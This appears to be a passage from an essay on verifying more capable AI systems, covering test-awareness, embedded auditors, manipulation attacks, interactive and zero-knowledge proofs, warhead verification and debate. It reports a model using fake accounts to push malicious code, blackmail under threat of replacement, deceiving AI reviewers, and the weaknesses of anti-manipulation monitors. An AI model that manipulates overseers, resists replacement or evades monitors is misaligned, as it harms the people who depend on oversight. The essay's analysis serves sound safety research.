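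Bad behaviour in a test is much better evidence than good behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by UK AISI, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such conduct as important evidence even if the model believed nothing was real.

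Newer models behaved better in the follow-up tests, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the tests. Tests can still reveal differences between models. UK AISI found that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, continued sabotage already under way in a scenario about twice as often as Opus 4.6. A test that finds misbehaviour is therefore still useful, but a clean result is weaker evidence the more easily the model could have recognised the test.

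Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deception, points out that under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should minimise the risk of models deceiving evaluators and add safety margins for uncertainty. But developers have little basis for deciding how large the margin should be if they don't know how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour.

### Who gets to look

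The 2025 experiment suggests that auditors need more access than a chat window provides, and companies have begun to let in a few outsiders. In October 2026 Anthropic gave "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so instead of publishing it, the company lets evaluators see it and publish their conclusions. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

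The six members of METR's team work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), their access is similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories. The company compares the team to resident bank examiners, but examiners usually have legal powers over the bank, while METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it is assessing.

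The power to redact has already affected a published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research, not hidden aims. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and describe the important gaps, so readers know that the conclusions rest partly on evidence they can't check. That is much better than a silent redaction, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment.

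OpenAI announced its own scheme in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The arrangements also cover disputes, interviews with employees and conflicts of interest.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says they will study whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and ask whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower task, in which its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal evaluations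 capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, a right it considers essential. Readers need this information to judge an audit that finds nothing, because an auditor who couldn't see the training data, for example, would have been less likely to find a planted objective.

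### Influence on the auditor

An auditor may spend weeks reading what a model writes, which gives the model many chances to influence the auditor. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) analyses a closely related danger, in which a model used inside an AI company manipulates employees into weakening its restrictions. Embedded assessors work among those employees, and METR's team uses the company's internal AI tools, so it might rely on models it is also assessing.

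Dassanayake and colleagues argue that a misaligned model would probably attempt manipulation, because people are often the weakest part of a security system. They think it would probably succeed against a company without specific defences, and that the consequences could be catastrophic. Their evidence that a model would make the attempt includes a test in which Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement. This shows that the model would manipulate people under pressure, but the researchers had designed the scenarios to create that pressure. Dassanayake and colleagues also accept that the models of 2025 probably couldn't sustain a sophisticated campaign in the real world.

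A company could try to show that its model is safe by arguing that the model is unable to manipulate people, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. As an example of a standard for the first argument, Dassanayake and colleagues give 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Meeting that standard would take about 4,600 attempts on each task with no successes. Realistic tests need human participants, so this would be very expensive.

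All three arguments get weaker as the model becomes more capable. The first fails once the model can manipulate people. The second relies on safeguards, and testing them requires a red team of attackers who can manipulate at least as well as the model. Such a team may not exist if the model is better than any human expert. The third depends largely on how the model behaves in tempting scenarios, which it may recognise as tests.

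The proposed safeguards fall into three groups. Some detect manipulation, some disrupt it by changing what passes between the model and people, and some strengthen the people and systems it might target. The analysis describes five in detail:

| Safeguard | How it works | Expected to help most against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A second AI reads the conversation | Threats and promises of reward | Sound-looking arguments and missing facts |
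| Paraphrasing | A second AI rewrites messages but keeps their meaning | Emotional or stylistic pressure | Lies, threats and rational arguments |
| Inquiry | A second AI questions claims before a person sees them | False claims | A weaker questioner may not notice what is missing |
| Memory sanitisation | A trusted AI deletes personal details the model has stored | Blackmail and tailored persuasion | May delete information needed for the work |
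| Staff training | Employees learn to recognise and report manipulation | Threats and bribes | Deception is hard to spot |

These are expectations, since nobody had tested the safeguards against manipulation when the analysis appeared. The gaps in the table matter for a pledge not to persuade, because a model could get past most of these defences by giving an auditor only true statements and good arguments while leaving out the facts that point the other way. The company can also limit access so that persuading one person isn't enough to do serious harm.

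Four of the five safeguards use a second AI, which the model might influence too. In the three oversight tests by Smith and colleagues, telling a model to deceive an AI reviewer raised the reviewer's approval rate by about 31 percentage points, telling it to persuade raised the rate by 19 points, and telling it to coerce raised it by 6. Part of the increase may come from persistence, because only the models told to exert influence could keep trying after a rejection.

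An effect of that size would matter a lot in an audit. Suppose an AI auditor catches 80% of concealed aims, with a false alarm rate of 5%, and the verifier initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a concealed aim. A clean result should lower that probability to 5%. If deception cuts the auditor's detection rate by 31 points, to 49%, the probability after a clean result is about 12%, but a verifier who doesn't know about the deception will still believe it is 5%.

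Dassanayake and colleagues also consider a model far more persuasive than any human, which could reliably convince most people of any view in a single conversation. They think any interaction with it would be "dangerous by default". A company using such a model would have to severely restrict the flow of information, and they leave open whether any safeguards would make it safe.

An auditor who can't safely talk to a model could still search its training data or study its internal workings, as the successful teams did in 2025. Both methods require the company's cooperation, so an outsider with only chat access couldn't safely audit such a model.

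## Proofs that a weak checker can demand from a strong party

Mathematicians have worked out how a weak party can check a much stronger one's claims without having to trust it. In an interactive proof, a prover makes a claim, and a verifier with limited computing power asks it randomly chosen questions. Completeness requires that an honest prover be able to convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness requires that no prover, however powerful, have more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Completeness in this sense has nothing to do with whether a declaration leaves anything out.

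*Interactive proofs*, a draft textbook chapter, gives an example. Marla says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi, and Arthur can test her claim without being able to taste it himself. While her back is turned, he pours each into an unmarked cup, choosing at random which goes on the left. She then says which is which. If she is guessing, her chance of being right 50 times in a row is about one in 10¹⁵.

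### Two networks that are not the same

The classic mathematical example is a proof of a negative, that two networks are not the same. A network is a set of numbered points, some of them joined by lines. Two networks count as the same if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. To prove that they are the same, the prover can hand over the renumbering. If they are different, the prover has nothing so simple to show, and a verifier who tried every renumbering of 20 points would have to check 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them.

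*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) describes a challenge that lets a prover convince a weaker verifier that two networks have different structures. Suppose network A is a chain, with lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and network B is a star, with lines 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one, renumbers its points at random and sends the result to the prover, who has to say which network it came from. If the prover receives 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3, it can see that no point has three lines, so the verifier must have picked the chain. This is easy to see with four points, but with thousands the verifier may be unable to tell the networks apart. It can still mark the answer because it knows which network it picked.

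Now suppose the prover is lying, and B is also a chain, with lines 3–1, 1–4 and 4–2. A shuffled chain is equally likely to have come from A or B. Nothing in it depends on the coin, so even a prover of unlimited intelligence can only guess:

| Rounds passed | Chance that a false claim gets this far | Probability that the claim is false, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 0.8% |
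| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.02% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 4 million |

The last column uses the same formula as for an empty search, with a false alarm rate of zero because an honest prover never fails. The starting suspicion still matters. A verifier who gave the claim only a one-in-a-million chance of being true would be roughly undecided after 20 rounds. But unlike nuclear inspectors and AI auditors, the verifier can calculate in advance a detection probability that holds even against a prover whose methods it can't imagine.

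The proof fails if the prover learns the result of the coin toss, which a far more capable agent might read from the verifier's computer. Goldwasser and Sipser proved in the 1980s that any interactive proof can be converted into one that works even when the prover sees the coin tosses, as long as it can't predict them.

A verifier can test whether two networks are really different by estimating how many versions they have between them. If a network of 20 points has no symmetries, renumbering it gives 20! different versions. Two different networks of this kind have twice as many versions between them as two that are really the same, because the latter share all their versions. The verifier announces a random target, and the prover has to find a version that matches it. In the textbook's protocol, an honest prover succeeds at least one and a half times as often as a cheating one. The verifier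 needs many more rounds to distinguish the two, but it doesn't have to keep anything secret.

### How far such proofs reach

Coins are essential because a prover that could predict every question could write out the whole conversation beforehand, and interaction would add nothing to an ordinary written proof. Mathematicians proved in 1990 that, with coins, interactive proofs can settle any question that a computer could answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, even if the computer would need an extremely long time. Interactive proofs of this kind cannot settle any other questions.

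The class includes sweeping negative claims, such as "none of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings of these 100 switches sets off the alarm". The method turns the alarm's rule into arithmetic. For example, an alarm might have two switches, x and y, each equal to 1 when on and 0 when off, and sound if at least one is on. The formula x + y − xy then equals 1 when the alarm sounds and 0 when it doesn't. The alarm sounds in three of the four settings. Suppose the prover claims it sounds in all four.

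The verifier asks for the total over both values of y, as a formula in x. The true answer is x + 1, which gives 1 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1, a total of three. To defend its false total, the prover has to send a different formula, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 and 3, a total of four. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5, and uses the alarm's formula to work out that the true value is 6. The prover's formula gives 11, so the verifier has caught the lie. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier chooses from a million numbers, the chance of missing the lie is at most one in a million.

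With 100 switches, the verifier handles one switch per round and evaluates the alarm's formula only once, at the end, so it needs about 100 rounds instead of checking 2¹⁰⁰ settings. The formulas may be curves that cross at several points, so the verifier has to choose from a larger range of numbers. Random sampling would almost certainly miss a single bad setting, but this method would catch a prover who denied it existed. But an honest prover may first have to add up all 2¹⁰⁰ cases, which no real computer can do. Practical systems therefore prove more modest claims, for example that a computer ran a particular program correctly.

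### Comparing warheads without seeing their design

The prover may also have a secret to keep. Goldreich and colleagues describe how to prove that two networks, A and B, are the same without revealing the renumbering that connects them. The prover sends a freshly shuffled copy, and the verifier picks A or B at random and asks how the copy matches it. An honest prover could answer for either network but answers for only one per copy. The verifier learns nothing else from the answer, because it could have shuffled A or B itself. If the networks are different, the copy can match only one of them, so the verifier catches the lie at least half the time. A proof that reveals nothing except that the claim is true is called a zero-knowledge proof.

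Arms control inspectors face a similar problem. They may need to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, but its owner won't let them measure the design. Most earlier proposals used an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurements and shows only whether the object passed. The owner worries that the device will leak the measurements, and the inspectors worry that the owner has rigged it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* aims to rely on such barriers as little as possible by never recording the secret.

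The method compares a test item with a reference item by passing fast neutrons through each. An array of detectors behind each item counts neutrons by forming bubbles. The owner secretly preloads the detectors with a "negative" of the warhead's image. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 1,800 counts at one spot. The owner preloads 3,200 there to bring the total to 5,000, and sets the preload at every other spot to reach the same total. With a genuine warhead, the inspector sees about 5,000 at every spot and learns nothing about the design.

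A dishonest owner could preload one array to suit a fake. If the fake adds 2,300 counts at that spot, a preload of 2,700 hides the difference. But the inspector decides at random which array goes behind which item:

| Inspector's choice | Genuine item | Fake item |
|---|---|---|
| Arrays placed as the owner hoped | 1,800 + 3,200 = 5,000 | 2,300 + 2,700 = 5,000 |
| Arrays swapped | 1,800 + 2,700 = 4,500 | 2,300 + 3,200 = 5,500 |

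Random variation in a count of 5,000 is only about 70, so an error of 500 is easy to see. An owner who cheats has a one-half chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a 3% chance over five rounds. Glaser and Goldston (2015) give 95% confidence after five rounds. Their images came from computer simulations. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) also used simulations, and calculated that the method could detect the removal of material from a test object while revealing "zero information".

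Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University led a laboratory test in 2016, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*. Arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes stood in for warheads, and the detectors were made of tiny superheated droplets, with no electronics for either side to tamper with. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports that the technique could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. The test is good evidence that the comparison works on simple objects, but not that it would catch every substitution in a real warhead.

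Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe the protocol as template matching. It needs a reference item that both sides accept as genuine, because two identical dummies would pass. Inspectors might reduce that risk by choosing the reference at random from missiles already in service, but they would still learn nothing about warheads that the owner never presented. The guarantee also depends on physics and equipment, and an owner with much better technology might be able to alter the counts in a way the inspectors hadn't considered.

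### Guarantees that depend on hard computation

The proof that two networks differ doesn't use codes, so it would hold even against a prover that could break every code. Many practical systems offer a weaker guarantee. Goldreich and colleagues distinguish proofs from "arguments", in which a prover could get a false claim accepted, but only by doing an infeasible amount of computing. The hashes in an agent's log and the signatures in a cloud server's attestation also depend on some computation staying hard.

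The designers of a zero-knowledge system can sometimes choose whether the prover or the verifier bears the risk that the cryptography will be broken. In one kind of system, nobody can prove a falsehood, but someone who breaks the encryption can read the prover's secret. In another, the secret is safe forever, but a prover who can do a computation assumed to be infeasible can lie. A weak verifier facing a far more capable prover should prefer the first kind.

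This choice became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had discovered flaws in some of the cryptography that internet security relies on. The flaws are mathematical and "have always existed". The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't tell which signatures or encrypted records to trust less. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency had already confirmed that a new discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in use.

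The findings don't affect the American post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by mid-2027. The findings don't affect the network proof either, though an attacker could still steal a verifier's secret coin tosses if the verifier stores them on a computer with weak encryption.

The new standards also depend on problems that people believe, but have not proved, to be hard. Several use structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published a separate quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, finds that the attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than older attacks do, and those are already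 far beyond practical reach. The group expects the attack to improve. It encourages combining schemes based on different mathematics, which would require a forger to break at least two schemes, and designing systems so that people can replace a broken scheme quickly.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that a model had helped find a much better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. The model also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of interactive proofs, argues that such discoveries make cryptography stronger (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She writes that confidence should come from a system's ability to withstand scrutiny, not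 from the absence of attacks. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is good when the people testing a system are about as capable as its attackers. It is weaker when the attacker is far more capable, because such an agent may know of attacks that no outsider has found, and the verifier can't calculate the chance of that as it can for 20 coin tosses.

### Why "this agent influenced nobody" doesn't fit

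The verifier and the prover both have complete copies of the two networks, which don't change. A claim that an agent has influenced nobody covers every message it sent, everything its helpers said and whatever people later repeated to one another. Nobody has a complete copy of that history, and it gets longer every day. The claim also depends on the baseline, which no record contains.

The verifier also lacks a suitable question. The network challenge works because only a prover with a true claim can reliably answer it. But keeping a promise not to persuade people gives an agent no extra ability, so an agent that has secretly persuaded a million people can solve any puzzle that an innocent one can.

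Interactive proofs can handle narrower claims about influence. If an operator published a hash of a log containing a million messages, it could prove, without revealing the messages, that every one passes a stated filter and that a particular model with a published system prompt wrote every reply. The second proof would rule out hidden instructions like those of the book-shopping assistant. Producing such a proof for a large model currently takes far more computation than running the model.

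The proof would still cover only the messages in the log, and it would miss any influence that the filter missed. For example, a filter that looked for false statements would pass an agent that sent people accurate articles favouring one party.

### Proofs of AI safety

*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) proposes that people use interactive proofs to question AI systems more capable than themselves, and that each generation of AI then question the next. Carlson suggests translating the rules that control an AI's behaviour into numbers, so that a verifier can test them with methods like those for checking whether a number is prime. He says this requires, among other things, a defined property to prove and a mathematical representation of it, and acknowledges that the field has no precise definition of "safety". Without one, the verifier has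 no safety property to test. Even with one, the proof would cover only the written rules, and someone would still have to show that the running system follows them.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that AI write programs that come with a mathematical proof that they meet a specification. Hardware would not run a program without a valid proof. This helps a weak verifier because a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. One existing checker is about 300 lines of code, which a person can read in full, and eloquence cannot make it accept a false proof.

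AI has become much better at finding proofs since 2023, so the specification now looks like the harder part. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) notes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* that machine-checked proofs are very sensitive to the wording of the theorem, which human experts often have to check. A program could be proven never to send email and still persuade people by posting on websites. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. They suggest starting with simpler requirements, such as making it impossible to enter a computer without valid credentials, before attempting "don't drive humanity extinct". They also expect that the proven programs will generally not be neural networks, because those are too messy to verify easily. Today's chatbots are neural networks, so they would first have to be converted into something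 else.

### Debate between AI systems

Debate is meant to provide some of the same benefit without a formal definition. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge. Suppose one says that none of the million messages in a log breaks a rule. The other has to point to only one that does, and the judge reads only that message. If the debaters disagree about the message, they can narrow the dispute to a sentence or a fact that the judge can check. With ideal debaters, a judge could in theory settle the same very large class of questions as an interactive proof can.

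Experiments have given fairly encouraging results when the judge lacks information that the debaters have. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had AI models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help, and AI judges 76%, compared with 48%. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed which quotations were genuine, but a debate about an agent's influence would often have no complete text to quote from.

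Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate worked better than having a single AI argue for an answer. But when the debaters had no text that the judges lacked, as in mathematics and coding questions, judges with a debate did not consistently do better than judges answering alone.

The weak point in a debate is the judge, a person or AI model who can be charmed or misled, unlike the verifier in an interactive proof, which follows a fixed procedure. A judge who falls for an argument once will probably fall for it again, so 20 debates don't reduce the error as much as 20 independent checks would. The debaters may also cooperate. If both are copies of a model with a concealed aim, they might both stay silent about a message that shows the promise was broken.

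An honest debater can also lose when a dishonest opponent builds a long argument in which each step looks plausible, because it may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a version of debate in which the second debater doesn't have to find the mistake and instead estimates how likely each step is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win under certain conditions, including that the conclusion doesn't depend on very small errors in those estimates. A case about slow persuasion may not meet that condition, because it could depend on adding up thousands of tiny biases.
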